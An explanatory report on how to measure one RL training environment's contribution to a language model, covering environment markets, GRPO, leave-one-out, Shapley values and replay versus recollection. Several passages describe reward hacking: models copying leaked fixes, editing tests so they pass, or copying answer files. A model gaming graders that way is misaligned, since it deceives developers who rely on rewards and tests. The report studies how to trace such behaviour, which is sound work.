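# How Reliably Can One Training Environment's Contribution to a Model's Behavior Be Valued?

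## What is an RL environment, and who needs to know what one is worth?

A reinforcement learning (RL) environment is a setting in which an AI model practices tasks and receives a score for each attempt. Companies that build large language models use these environments after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. During RL, the model attempts a task several times, a grader scores the attempts, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make the higher-scoring attempts more likely.

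In early 2026, Barber and Denain gathered input from 18 people at environment startups and AI labs for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. They report that the current wave of RL environments began with OpenAI's o1 model, which was trained on math and coding problems whose answers a program could check. Developers have since added imitation shopping sites, spreadsheets, financial terminals and office chat programs. Because they train one model on many of these at once, it is hard to tell what any single environment added to or took away from the finished model.

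### One environment, taken apart

An RL environment for coding might contain, for example, a fixed version of a code repository in which some tests fail, plus an operating system and tools for reading files, editing them and running commands. The task is an instruction, such as to fix a certain bug, together with a grader. The grader here runs the tests and gives a reward of 1 if they pass and 0 if they don't. A rollout is one complete attempt at the task, from reading the instruction to submitting the fix. The mixture is the set of environments in a training run and the share of training that each receives.

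Making such tasks in bulk means discarding many candidates. SWE-rebench, a public collection of coding tasks, started from about 450,000 proposed code changes on GitHub, according to *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026). A candidate was kept only if at least one test failed before the human programmer's fix, every failing test passed after it, and the fix broke nothing that had worked before. That left 21,336 tasks, under 5% of the candidates.

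People in the field use the word "environment" loosely. Barber and Denain use it for the setting, and use "task" for the instruction and its grader. By their definition, one copy of Excel might have hundreds of tasks, while a repository often has just one, since setting up another repository takes little work. Some people call each such setting an environment, and others use the word for a whole collection of them. Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments* explains that Prime Intellect, a company that runs a public hub for environments, uses the word to include the task, the grading rubric and the harness (the software through which the model acts).

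The wide sense of "environment", which covers the setting, tasks and graders, is better for valuation. Suppliers usually sell all three together, and the tasks greatly affect what the bundle does. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026) gives an example from Calendar Gym, a scheduling environment by the data company Turing. Using the same simulated calendars, agents succeeded about 90% of the time when tasks named calendars by their exact identifiers, and about 40% when the same tasks described the calendars in ordinary language.

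### Why the model learns nothing from a task it always passes

A common training algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), judges each rollout against other rollouts of the same task. If attempt $i$ earns reward $r_i$, and the rewards for the whole group of attempts have mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, the algorithm gives that attempt an "advantage":

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{s}$$

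Suppose the model tries to fix the repository bug eight times and two attempts pass. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing rollout gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. The update then makes the steps in the two passing rollouts more probable and the steps in the six failing ones less probable.

If all eight pass, every reward equals the mean, so every numerator is zero and the task contributes nothing to the weight update. The denominator is also zero, so programmers add a tiny constant to it. The same thing happens if all eight fail. Some failures may have come much closer than others, but a pass-or-fail grader scores them all the same. A grader that awards partial credit can sometimes fix this by separating them.

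How often a group is useless depends on the pass rate and the group's size. If the model solves a task 2% of the time, about 85% of groups of eight will contain only failures, but only about 27% of groups of 64 will. This is presumably why several people who spoke to Barber and Denain wanted a pass rate of at least 2 or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. Brendan Foody, chief executive of the data company Mercor, similarly says in Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, the transcript of a 2026 talk, that ideally the model fails on a single try but succeeds once or twice in sixteen.

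An environment's usefulness depends on the model training in it and changes during training. Tasks with a 0% pass rate can become learnable once the model has learned enough from the rest of the training mixture. One of Barber and Denain's contacts suggested dropping a task when its pass rate reaches about 70%. (At that rate, a group of eight attempts still contains both passes and failures about 94% of the time, so the reason is probably that harder tasks make better use of the computing budget.) Environments also become less useful to newer models. *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million* (Shao, 2026) reports an estimate from Jerry Wu, who runs Halluminate, a seller of finance environments, that their complexity has to double roughly every six to eight months to keep challenging the best models. Any estimate of an environment's worth therefore has to specify the model and the training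 mixture.

### What counts as behavior

A buyer hopes an environment will change the model's behavior. Part of that is capability, meaning whether the model can fix a bug or build a spreadsheet. The rest is alignment, meaning whether the model does the job without gaming the grader, avoids harmful actions along the way, and reports honestly on what it did.

A single environment can affect both. In the repository example, a careless builder may leave the model access to later versions of the code, which contain the real fix. The model can then copy the fix, as one of Barber and Denain's interviewees described models doing. The tests pass, the grader gives a 1, and by the arithmetic above the algorithm makes copying more likely next time. Earning a high reward without doing what the task intended is called reward hacking, and on a chart of average reward it looks the same as learning to program.

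Some sellers now grade an agent's conduct as well as its results. *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Plato, a startup that builds simulated workplaces, checks how an agent reached its result and whether it followed the rules. This is the company's own description, and following the rules of a simulated accounts department is narrower than being honest in general.

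Developers learn about these properties by running evaluations, which are tests of the trained model and have weaknesses of their own. AI Engineer's *State of Data* (2026), a write-up of a talk by Sean Cai, who writes about data markets, treats a benchmark score under one harness as a single sample from a distribution whose spread may never have been measured. Cai also ran a private finance test in which two leading models finished within three points of each other. One was better at arithmetic and the other at method, but the total score didn't show this. He doesn't give the scoring scale or the number of repetitions, so the three-point gap is weak evidence, but the general worry seems right. If a test can't separate two models with opposite faults, it will also miss an environment that improves one skill at the expense of another.

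### What buyers pay, and what they check

The trade happens mostly under private contracts, so the public prices come from interviews and talks.

| What is for sale | Reported price | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| One task, usual range | $200 to $2,000 | Barber and Denain |
| One very complex software task | $20,000, rarely | Barber and Denain |
| One task from Mercor | $50 to $10,000 | Sequoia Capital |
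| Copy of a simple website | about $20,000 | Kourabi and Patel |
| Close copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 | Barber and Denain, from one interviewee |
| A supplier's contract | often six to seven figures a quarter | Barber and Denain |

Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that a buyer who wants to be the only customer pays roughly four to five times the ordinary price. Foody said in the Sequoia talk that certain leading labs might buy 50,000 tasks a month from Mercor, which at $2,000 each would come to $100 million a month. These figures come from a few people's recollections and sales talk, so they are only good enough for order-of-magnitude estimates.

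Buyers inspect environments before paying for them. Resistance to reward hacking came up more consistently than anything else in the Epoch AI interviews, and one founder said that achieving it takes many rounds of checking. Buyers also look at pass rates and at whether difficulty rises smoothly across the set of tasks. A task that no rollout solves may be impossible, so a careful supplier has a second person solve it blind. Foody says Mercor runs ten rollouts of the model it wants to improve, scores them all, and has people and AI reviewers check whether the scores match the goal of the task.

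All these checks concern the product before training. After the sale, the supplier often doesn't know how it is used. A lab may use an environment for reinforcement learning, as a benchmark, or as a source of good rollouts for the model to imitate, and one founder told Barber and Denain that how customers split among these uses would be "pretty hard to answer." Kourabi and Patel add that labs reuse website copies for later models and feed the records of old runs back into other stages of training. Buyers may not know much more than sellers. Cai thinks both can end up optimizing without a clear idea of which data helps, and he reports that labs spread their orders over 20 to 30 vendors because they don't trust any one vendor to keep up quality at volume.

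Prices therefore mostly follow the cost of building plus an inspection. In Foody's example, a task takes an expert ten hours at $150 an hour, so it costs $1,500, and the seller adds a margin. Consistent with this, Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to its contractors, according to 茄子 (2026), *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information.

Foody also describes a second method, which is to estimate what a goal, such as topping a leaderboard, is worth to the customer and work back to a price per task. This accounts for the value of the result, but only as an estimate made before training. The nearest thing to a measured effect in the talk is Mercor's own training run, which used about $500,000 of computing to train an open model, GLM 4.7, on 1,800 professional tasks. The model's score on corporate law tasks rose from 4.7% to 26.6%. This is decent evidence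 that the whole set helps that model. It doesn't show how much the set would add to a different model that already trains on forty other things, or which of the 1,800 tasks are useful.

### A growing market

The sums have grown quickly in the second half of 2026. Mercor took in $614 million in the first six months of the year, about 91% of it from companies that build AI models, according to 茄子's summary. That figure covers all its data work, including environments. Mercor then bought Deeptune, which had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications. *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) announced that Mercor had raised $750 million in November at a $20 billion valuation. By late November the company was planning an office in Asia and looking for customers among Chinese model developers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion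 as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

Smaller sellers are doing well too. Halluminate has nine employees, and Wu told Shao that it sells to four of the top five closed-model US labs and has annualized revenue in the mid-eight figures. Bespoke Labs raised $40 million in July (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*), and Plato raised $16 million in October.

Compute still costs far more than environments. In September 2025 Anthropic was reportedly discussing spending over $1 billion on environments during the following year. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

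### Three parties who want a number

The developer choosing a mixture of environments has a fixed compute budget, so every rollout in one environment leaves less compute for the others. Mechanize, a company that sells coding environments, estimates that labs spend about $2,400 on compute per task during training, which is more than most tasks cost to buy. By that estimate, a bad task bought for $200 can also waste about $2,400 of compute. The developer needs a forecast of how the next model will differ if a given environment gets more of the training run, less of it, or none.

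A supplier wants to be paid for what its environment contributed to the model. It can't see the training run, so it depends for evidence on the customer, who benefits from a low valuation. Perhaps thirty vendors supplied products for the same model, so someone also has to divide the credit among them. The Shapley value, from game theory, is a standard tool for this. A supplier whose environment made the model more honest but no better at coding would currently have trouble showing that it had delivered anything, which matters if developers ever want to pay for alignment.

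The safety team usually gets involved after something has gone wrong. Suppose the finished model often edits tests so that they pass, and the team wants to know which environment taught it to. A value averaged over all behaviors won't help, because the environment responsible may well be one of the best in the mixture for coding skill. But the team can accept a less precise answer than the supplier can. A ranking that puts the leaky repository among the ten most suspicious environments would be enough, because people can then read the rollouts from those ten.

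## What exactly is being measured when we speak of one environment's contribution?

An environment's contribution is the difference between the model the lab trained and the model it would have trained if it had treated that environment differently. The second model usually doesn't exist, so someone has to specify it. The developer, the supplier and the safety team can each choose a reasonable specification and still get different numbers for the same environment, sometimes with opposite signs.

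### The outcome score

Let $N$ be the set of all environments in the mixture and $S$ any subset of it. The outcome score $v(S)$ is the measured behavior of a model trained on $S$, for example its score on a coding or honesty test. The model the lab actually trained scores $v(N)$, and the starting model, before any RL, scores $v(\emptyset)$. This is the usual set-up in data valuation, except that the subsets there normally consist of single training examples instead of environments, as in *Data Banzhaf* (2022).

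Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, point out that such a score depends on both a training procedure, which turns $S$ into a model, and a metric, which turns the model into a number. The lab has settled the procedure only for $N$, the selection it trained on. For any other selection, someone has to decide how the lab would have trained on it.

Their example is a regression with 100 variables and 1,000 records. With fewer than 100 records, the standard method has no unique answer. An analyst could switch to a method that works with little data, or could treat such a small set as worthless. Both choices are defensible, but they give the records different values. Something similar could happen with environments. A model trained for 1,000 steps on honesty tests alone might end up hedging every answer, and a competent lab would have stopped that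 run early. It isn't obvious whether $v(S)$ should describe the model that hedges everything or the one from the shorter run.

Diehl and Wilson also show that someone who wants to favor certain contributors can easily search the defensible definitions for one that favors them. Buyers and sellers should therefore agree on the definition before anyone sees the values.

### Removing an environment, adding it, or turning it down

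The most familiar comparison removes environment $i$ from the full mixture. The result is its leave-one-out value:

$$v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$$

One can also add the environment to the bare model, which gives $v(\{i\}) - v(\emptyset)$. Suppose a mixture has two coding environments that teach much the same skills. The bare model scores 20 on a coding test, either environment alone raises the score to 50, and both together raise it to 52. Each environment is then worth 30 points when measured by addition and 2 when measured by removal. The first value is relevant to a lab buying its first coding environment, and the second to a lab deciding whether to keep paying for both.

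*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports both kinds of result for a real model, though one trained on pairs of better and worse answers rather than by RL. The researchers trained versions of OLMo-3.1-32B on all eight domains of data, on all but one, and on each alone. One measure was the true positive rate minus the false positive rate on an introspection test. Training on all eight domains gave 14.4 points. Removing the code data lowered the score by only 0.2 points, while removing the safety data lowered it by 2.9. But code alone gave 8.3 points and safety alone only 3.8. The errors on these scores are mostly a little over 2 points, so this reversal could be chance. Multilingual data is a clearer case, since the model scored only 8.3 points without it and 14.9 when trained on it alone.

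A third option is to change the environment's weight slightly. Let $w$ be its share of training relative to now, so that $w=1$ is the present mixture and $w=0$ is removal. The value of a small change is the slope $dv/dw$ at $w=1$. Removal adds up all the slopes on the way down to zero:

$$v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\}) = \int_0^1 \frac{dv}{dw}\,dw$$

The slope at $w=1$ equals the leave-one-out value if the score rises linearly with $w$, but training usually has diminishing returns. If the score followed $40 + 20(1-e^{-3w})$, removing the environment would lower the score by 19 points, while cutting its share by a tenth would lower it by about a third of a point. The slope, which influence functions estimate, is the right quantity for making small adjustments to a mixture. A developer who mistook it for the environment's total value might discard a very useful environment.

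### Where the freed compute goes

Suppose a lab trains a model for 1,000 steps, divided equally among four environments. If it removes one environment, it can keep the other three at 250 steps each, for a run of 750, or it can keep the run at 1,000 steps and give each about 333.

Suppose the full run scores 60, the 750-step run 58 and the new 1,000-step run 61. The environment then contributed +2 points by the first rule and −1 by the second. Training on it raised the score, but giving its steps to the other three environments raised the score more. A developer with a fixed budget needs the second comparison. A safety team would probably prefer the first, because the second gives the other environments a third more training, which could itself change the behavior under investigation.

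In *LatentGym*, Mittal, Castellani and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on four text games for about 850 steps. They then left out each game in turn and trained on the other three for about 650. Three-quarters of 850 is about 638, so they roughly dropped the missing game's steps rather than giving them to the other three. This suited their aim of testing how well training on three games carried over to the fourth, but it wouldn't tell a lab whether the fourth game had been a good use of the time.

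*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), which concerns fine-tuning on fixed examples, holds tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) constant instead of steps, because average answer length differed more than twofold among its four domains. Each mixture divides 230,447 tokens equally among its domains. A domain's portion of a mixture also contains the same examples as the single-domain run of that size, so the researchers can subtract one result from the other without differences in that domain's examples affecting the comparison. This design is hard to copy in RL, because rollout length depends on the model and may change when an environment is removed.

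### Which model, which test, which run

The same training is worth more to some models than to others. Kwan, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE*, applied one RL recipe to three models of similar size. One copy of the model wrote open-ended tasks based on documents, and another copy learned to carry them out. Averaged over eight benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 24.4 to 34.8, OLMo-3-7B from 30.7 to 38.5, and Qwen3-8B from 37.7 to 43.1. So the strongest starting model gained about half as much as the weakest. (Part of the difference may come from the tasks, since each model wrote its own.)

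For comparison, Kwan and colleagues also trained the models on about 9,000 ready-made prompts. Qwen3-8B's average score rose by 3.8 points, but its creative writing score fell from 24.9 to 21.0. The measured value of the prompts therefore depends on the test, which is another reason to report a separate value for each behavior that matters. *Data Banzhaf* also notes that the score used in data valuation often has no direct relation to monetary value, so setting a supplier's payment would require a further rule for converting points into money.

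The result also depends on chance, since two runs that differ only in their seed produce different models. A developer planning the next run wants the average of $v(S)$ over seeds. A supplier with a claim on the revenue from one released model might reasonably care about the run that produced it, but an environment's contribution to a single run is harder to measure. In ordinary training on fixed examples, a researcher can reuse the seed and keep most of the data order the same with and without the component. In RL this works only until the first changed update, after which the two models generate different rollouts.

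### The model produces its own training data

Most methods for valuing data assume that removing one item leaves the others unchanged. If a lab removes an RL environment, the tasks in the remaining environments can stay the same, but the rollouts will change because a differently trained model generates them. A change at step 10 can alter nearly all the data the model learns from at step 500.

*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) distinguishes two ways to measure the effect of changing one part of training. In a replay, the researcher makes the change and then trains the changed model on the later data exactly as recorded. In a recollection, the researcher keeps the recorded data only up to the change, and the changed model collects its own data from then on. The two methods are equivalent when the dataset is fixed.

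His main example is a two-round bandit, a standard toy problem in which a learner chooses between slot machines with unknown odds. Let $p$ be the learner's probability of choosing machine A over machine B. If the chosen machine pays, the learner raises its log-odds of choosing that machine by $\eta$, the learning rate, divided by the probability it had given that choice, so an unlikely choice that pays causes a larger update. If the machine doesn't pay, $p$ stays the same.

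Suppose $p$ starts at 25%. In round 1 the learner picks A, receives a reward, and $p$ rises to 50%. In round 2 A is certain to give a reward, B gives one 95% of the time, and $\eta$ is 2. Rege's proof covers these values. To find what the first reward contributed to the final $p$, we cancel its update, so the learner enters round 2 with $p$ still at 25%.

| Round 2 | Chance with the first update | Final *p* with it | Chance without the first update | Final *p* without it |
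|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, pays | 50% | 98.2% | 25% | 99.9% |
| B, pays | 47.5% | 1.8% | 71.25% | 2.3% |
| B, doesn't pay | 2.5% | 50% | 3.75% | 25% |

Replay keeps the original chances and changes only the final values. Under replay, canceling the update raises the average final $p$ from 51.2% to 51.7%, so the update seems to have done slight harm. If the data are collected again without the update, the chances change too, and the average falls to 27.5%. By that measure, the update raised the average by nearly 24 percentage points.

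The first two rows show why. For a given rewarded choice in the second round, a learner that entered the round at 25% ends with a slightly higher chance of choosing A, because the update toward A is larger or the update toward B is smaller. But that learner is also much less likely to choose A in the second round, and replay leaves this out. Rege's main text attributes the opposite signs to an unrewarded choice that pushes the learner toward the better machine. That can't be right, because an unrewarded choice has no effect under his update rule. The proof in his appendix is correct and starts from a rewarded choice, as above.

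### What the logs can't tell us

For a small change in the weight of one recorded interaction, Rege proves that

$$I_{\text{recollection}} = \mathbb{E}[I_{\text{replay}}] + \sum_c \dot{Q}(c)\,F(c)$$

Here $c$ ranges over all the ways the rest of training could go, and $F(c)$ is the final score after $c$. $\dot{Q}(c)$ is the rate at which the probability of $c$ changes as the interaction gets more weight. The first term is the replay effect averaged over possible futures, and the second comes from changes in how likely each future is. The second term is zero if later data don't depend on the learner, or if every future leads to the same score.

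Rege proves that, in general, no number of replays is enough to work out the second term. In his counterexample, changing the weight of round 1 by $\epsilon$ leaves the learner in state $\epsilon$ instead of 0. In round 2 the environment returns 1 with probability $\sigma(\gamma\epsilon)$ and otherwise 0, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\gamma$ is a property of the environment. The final score is the number returned.

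In the original run $\epsilon$ is 0, so the probability is one half whatever $\gamma$ is. On a fixed log the number has already been returned, so changing the weight has no effect on it. Environments with $\gamma=0$ and $\gamma=100$ therefore produce identical logs on average and identical replay results, but the true recollection effect is $\gamma/4$, which is 0 for the first and 25 for the second. Measuring this effect requires changing the learner and seeing what data it then gets.

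There is an important exception. If the learner affects later data only through its choice of actions, and the probabilities of those actions are known, one can reweight each recorded future by how much more or less likely the changed learner was to produce it:

$$\Lambda = \prod_s \frac{\pi_{\text{changed}}(a_s \mid x_s)}{\pi_{\text{original}}(a_s \mid x_s)}$$

Here $a_s$ is the action in round $s$ and $x_s$ is the situation in which the learner took it. We must also know the update rule and be able to compute the final score from the original data, and the original learner must have had some chance of taking any action the changed learner would take.

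A coding environment roughly fits this description. A repository responds to a command the same way whatever the model's weights are, and the lab can compute the probability of every token. The recipe from Kwan and colleagues fits less well, because the model that writes the tasks trains against the current solver, so the tasks depend on the learner. Even for coding, long runs are likely to cause trouble. If 10,000 tokens each become 0.1% more likely, the weight of that future grows about 22,000-fold, so a few futures dominate the average. A lab also normally has only one recorded future to reweight.

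Replay is sometimes good enough. Rege shows that in the bandit, with a small learning rate and choices that stay far from certain, the gap between replay and recollection is of order $\eta^2$, while the effect itself is of order $\eta$. But the bound grows with the number of rounds left, and removing an environment changes hundreds of updates rather than one. In *RL-IF*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) used two simulated robots to compare estimates that include the shift in later data with estimates that leave it out. Both versions predicted the results of retraining about equally well, with rank correlations of 0.192 and 0.191 on one robot. That is mildly reassuring, but the test covered only two rounds of training, and with correlations this low, both versions could easily have missed an effect. Liu and colleagues caution that the pattern "need not hold universally."

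Rege also defines a compromise in which the changed learner collects fresh data for a limited number of rounds, after which the data-generating process returns to its original form. The error is the sum of what the omitted rounds would have contributed, so it is small if the effect on later data fades quickly.

### From single interactions to whole environments

Rege argues that a claim about attribution is incomplete until it specifies the unit, the treatment of the future, and the target (the quantity that the change is supposed to affect). Methods for valuing environments differ on all three:

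| Method | Unit | Later data | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining without an environment | The whole environment | Collected afresh | Any test of the finished model |
| Typical gradient method on a finished run's logs | A rollout or task, summed over the environment | As recorded | Estimated change in the final model or a nearby checkpoint |
| Rege's recollection effect | One recorded interaction | Collected afresh | The final model |

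Retraining without the environment measures re-collection from the first step onward. The remaining environments supply the same tasks, but the new model makes its own attempts at them. Gradient methods applied to logs mostly measure replay, although some built for RL try to account for the change in later data. The two approaches can therefore give different results even if both calculations are accurate.

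Suppose an environment for handling files comes early in training and helps the model with spreadsheet tasks later. The model solves 2% of the spreadsheet tasks with the file training and 0.2% without it. In groups of eight attempts, about 15% of groups then contain a success with the file training, and under 2% without it. Since GRPO provides no learning signal when every attempt in a group fails, a model retrained without the file environment would learn very little about spreadsheets. In a replay, the model without file training would still train on the recorded successes, few of which it could have produced itself. If it learned well from them, the file environment would look almost unnecessary.

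A model might not learn well from replayed data, however. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained pairs of game-playing agents on the same data in the same order, with only one agent in each pair choosing the moves. Across 57 Atari games, the passive agents generally failed to learn properly from data that worked for their partners. In another experiment, the passive agent started as an exact copy of a trained agent and learned from games played by the frozen original, but its play still deteriorated quickly in all but the easiest games. These agents learned by estimating the value of each move, a method quite different from GRPO, so the effect may be weaker in language models. It is still a reason not to treat a replay as a forecast of what retraining would produce.

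The choice between replay and recollection also affects which environment is blamed for bad behavior. Suppose training on a leaky repository teaches the model to look for answer files, and the model later finds some in the spreadsheet environment and earns high rewards by copying them. A replay without the repository keeps those spreadsheet rollouts, so the model still trains on cheating and the repository looks fairly harmless. In a recollection without the repository, the model might never search for the files. A safety team can use the replay result to decide which recorded rollouts to filter out of this run, but it needs recollection to find out whether removing the repository would prevent the cheating next time.

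## Can the Shapley value divide the credit among environments?

Removing environments one at a time gives each a value, but those values rarely add up to the improvement from the whole mixture, which makes them awkward to use for dividing a payment. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing a group's winnings among its members, and since 2019 researchers have applied it to training data. The rule divides the whole improvement and treats near-duplicates more sensibly than removal does. But it needs far more training runs, and its values can be a poor guide to which environments a lab should keep.

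### Averaging over every order

Imagine adding the environments to the mixture one at a time and noting how much each raises the outcome score when it arrives. An early arrival gets credit for skills that a later one would have taught anyway, so Shapley's rule averages over all possible orders. In a mixture $N$ of $n$ environments, the value of environment $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

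The bracket is the marginal contribution of $i$ to the set $S$. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. These orders only set the weights in the average. To find $v(S)$, the lab trains one model on everything in $S$ together, so the Shapley value doesn't measure whether coding practice works better before or after honesty training.

Suppose A and B are near-duplicate coding environments and C teaches something different. The starting model scores 0. Training on A or B alone gives a score of 10, and training on C alone gives 2. A and B together give 11, A or B with C gives 14, and all three give 15.

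| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| A, C, B | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| B, A, C | 1 | 10 | 4 |
| B, C, A | 1 | 10 | 4 |
| C, A, B | 12 | 1 | 2 |
| C, B, A | 1 | 12 | 2 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 5.83 | 5.83 | 3.33 |

Each row adds up to 15, so the averages do too. The leave-one-out values are 1 for A, 1 for B and 4 for C, which add up to only 6 of the 15 points. The values for A and B are low because when either one is removed, the model still learns almost all of the same things from the other. Removing both would lose 13 points.

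A buyer deciding whether to drop A still wants the leave-one-out value. If B and C are staying, dropping A loses only 1 point, but a buyer who went by the Shapley value would pay for 5.83 points. The buyer has to make these decisions one at a time, because once A is gone, dropping B loses 12 points.

Leave-one-out values can also add up to more than the environments contribute together. For example, a model may need a file-handling environment before it can learn much from a spreadsheet environment. Suppose the model scores 2 after training on the file environment alone, 1 after training on the spreadsheet environment alone, and 15 after training on both. Removing the file environment lowers the score by 14 points and removing the spreadsheet environment lowers it by 13, so a lab that paid according to leave-one-out values would pay for 27 points and get 15. The Shapley values are 8 for the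 file environment and 7 for the spreadsheet environment, which add up to 15.

For a supplier, the Shapley value has an uncomfortable feature. Without B in the mixture, A would be worth 11 and C would be worth 3. When a rival starts selling B, the value of A falls to 5.83, although nothing about A has changed. (One supplier owning both A and B would collect 11.67, which is a small incentive to sell copies.)

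### Shapley's four conditions

Shapley proved that only his rule meets four conditions. One of them, efficiency, requires the values to add up to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$, the whole improvement over the starting model. A lab that sets aside a fixed sum for suppliers can then pay out exactly that sum. Efficiency only ensures that the total is right, and doesn't mean that A's 5.83 points can be found somewhere in the finished model.

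Symmetry requires equal values for two environments that add the same amount to every set, regardless of who built them or what they cost to build.

Under the null player condition, an environment that never changes the score gets a value of zero. A useless environment may still change the score, depending on what the lab does with the compute freed by leaving it out. If every run lasts 1,000 steps, adding a useless environment takes steps away from useful ones, so its value is negative. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *ShapleyLaw*, where they valued the languages in pretraining data. They gave each language a fixed amount of data, so adding one never took anything from the others.

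Additivity means that if the outcome score is the sum of two scores, an environment's value is the sum of its values for each. A lab that cares about both capability and alignment can therefore test the same trained models for coding and for honesty, calculate two values for each environment, and combine them with whatever weights it likes. Additivity doesn't help with a rule such as "coding points count only if the model passes the honesty test", because the resulting score isn't a sum of the two scores.

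*What is your data worth?* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2019) applied the Shapley value to training data under the name Data Shapley. It listed symmetry, the null player condition and additivity as the requirements of fairness, and left out efficiency. The leave-one-out method meets all three requirements, although the paper says it does not. In the example above, it gives the interchangeable A and B equal values, as symmetry requires. *Data Banzhaf* correctly states that many rules satisfy these three conditions, and that economists call them semivalues. Leave-one-out and the Shapley value are both semivalues, but only the Shapley value is efficient.

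The formal case for Shapley over leave-one-out therefore rests on efficiency. *Beta Shapley* (Kwon and Zou, 2021) argues that efficiency isn't essential in machine learning, since multiplying every value by a constant leaves the ranking unchanged. That is right for a researcher looking for bad data, but a lab dividing a fixed payment needs values that add up to the total. It could rescale the leave-one-out values to total 15, making them 2.5, 2.5 and 10. But the scaling factor would differ between tests, so an environment's coding and honesty values would no longer add up to its value on the two tests combined.

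### What it costs

Computing exact Shapley values for ten environments requires scores for all $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ sets of environments. The lab can score the empty set by testing the starting model, so it must train 1,023 models per seed, compared with 11 for leave-one-out. If each run cost roughly $500,000, which is what Mercor spent on training GLM 4.7, one seed would cost about $510 million, or about half that if smaller sets got proportionally shorter runs. Forty environments would have about 1.1 trillion sets.

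The usual shortcut is to sample orders. The lab draws a random order, trains a model on the first environment, another on the first two, and so on, and records how much each added environment contributes. An environment's average contribution over many orders approaches its Shapley value. Each order yields a contribution for every environment, and these contributions sum to the full improvement.

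*Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) proposes using 64 orders to value data sources and storing past scores so that no set needs training twice. With ten environments, 64 random orders would contain about 356 different sets on average, roughly a third of all possible sets. If A's contributions varied between orders as much as they do in the table above, its estimated value would have a standard error of about 0.6 points, not counting noise in the scores.

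Ghorbani and Zou save more computation by stopping each order early. Once the score comes within a small tolerance of $v(N)$, they give all the remaining items zero credit. This works well for thousands of similar examples, where those added late change the score little. It is riskier for environments. Suppose two remain, one of which would raise the honesty score by 5 points and the other lower it by 5. The score already equals $v(N)$ before either is added, so both get zero credit.

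The problem is manageable only because the data is grouped into environments. Valuing Mercor's 1,800 tasks separately would involve $2^{1800}$ sets, a number with 542 digits, and the effect of any one task would probably be too small to detect. But grouping makes the values depend on where someone draws the boundaries. If A and B came as one package, the package would be worth 12 and C would be worth 3, instead of 11.67 for A and B combined and 3.33 for C. A single value for a package also doesn't show which of its tasks are good.

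### Tests on ordinary data, and noisy scores

Most tests of these methods check whether low values identify bad data. Ghorbani and Zou planted mislabeled examples in three datasets and inspected the data from the lowest value upward. Data Shapley needed the fewest inspections to find the bad labels. Leave-one-out did reasonably well with one type of model, but only about as well as random inspection with the other two.

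They also valued whole sources, which is closer to valuing environments. The players were 22 British health centers, and the score was a model's accuracy at predicting cancer. For colon cancer, the Nottingham center had a clearly negative value. Ghorbani and Zou suggest this is because age differed sharply between healthy and diagnosed people in the full data ($p = 1.5 \times 10^{-6}$) but not significantly in Nottingham ($p = 0.14$). This is weak support, because an average center had only about 145 of the 3,180 patients, and a small sample gives a larger $p$ even when the pattern is the same. Still, a buyer could treat a negative value as a reason to look more closely at a source. Ghorbani and Zou don't propose paying people exactly their Shapley value.

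Kwon and Zou tried to improve on Data Shapley with Beta Shapley, which drops the efficiency requirement and can put more weight on small sets. When most of a dataset is already in place, one more example changes the score very little, so its measured contribution is mostly noise. They flipped a tenth of the labels in 15 datasets and measured how well each method detected the flipped labels, using the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect detector. A version called Beta(16,1) averaged 0.458, Data Shapley 0.411 and leave-one-out 0.178. When they removed the lowest-valued points and retrained, ordinary Data Shapley did slightly better than the rest.

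The Beta(16,1) weights are probably a poor fit for environments. A mixture has perhaps ten or forty environments rather than hundreds of examples, so each may still matter when it is added last. Labs also release models trained on the full mixture, and Beta(16,1) gives almost no weight to that case.

*Data Banzhaf* deals with noise from the random seed. In one experiment, neural networks trained with five different seeds produced five lists of values for the same 20 images. The average rank correlation between the lists was 0.038 for Shapley values and 0.001 for leave-one-out, so the rankings were close to random. A whole environment should move the score much more than one image does. The paper proposes the Banzhaf value, a semivalue from the study of voting that gives every set equal weight.

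To compare rules, the paper defines a safety margin: the smallest disturbance to the scores that could reverse the order of two clearly different items. Among all semivalues, Banzhaf's has the largest. The four rules give these values in the example with A, B and C:

| Rule | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Shapley | 5.83 | 5.83 | 3.33 | 15 |
| Banzhaf | 6 | 6 | 3.5 | 15.5 |
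| Beta(16,1) | 9.58 | 9.58 | 2.22 | 21.4 |

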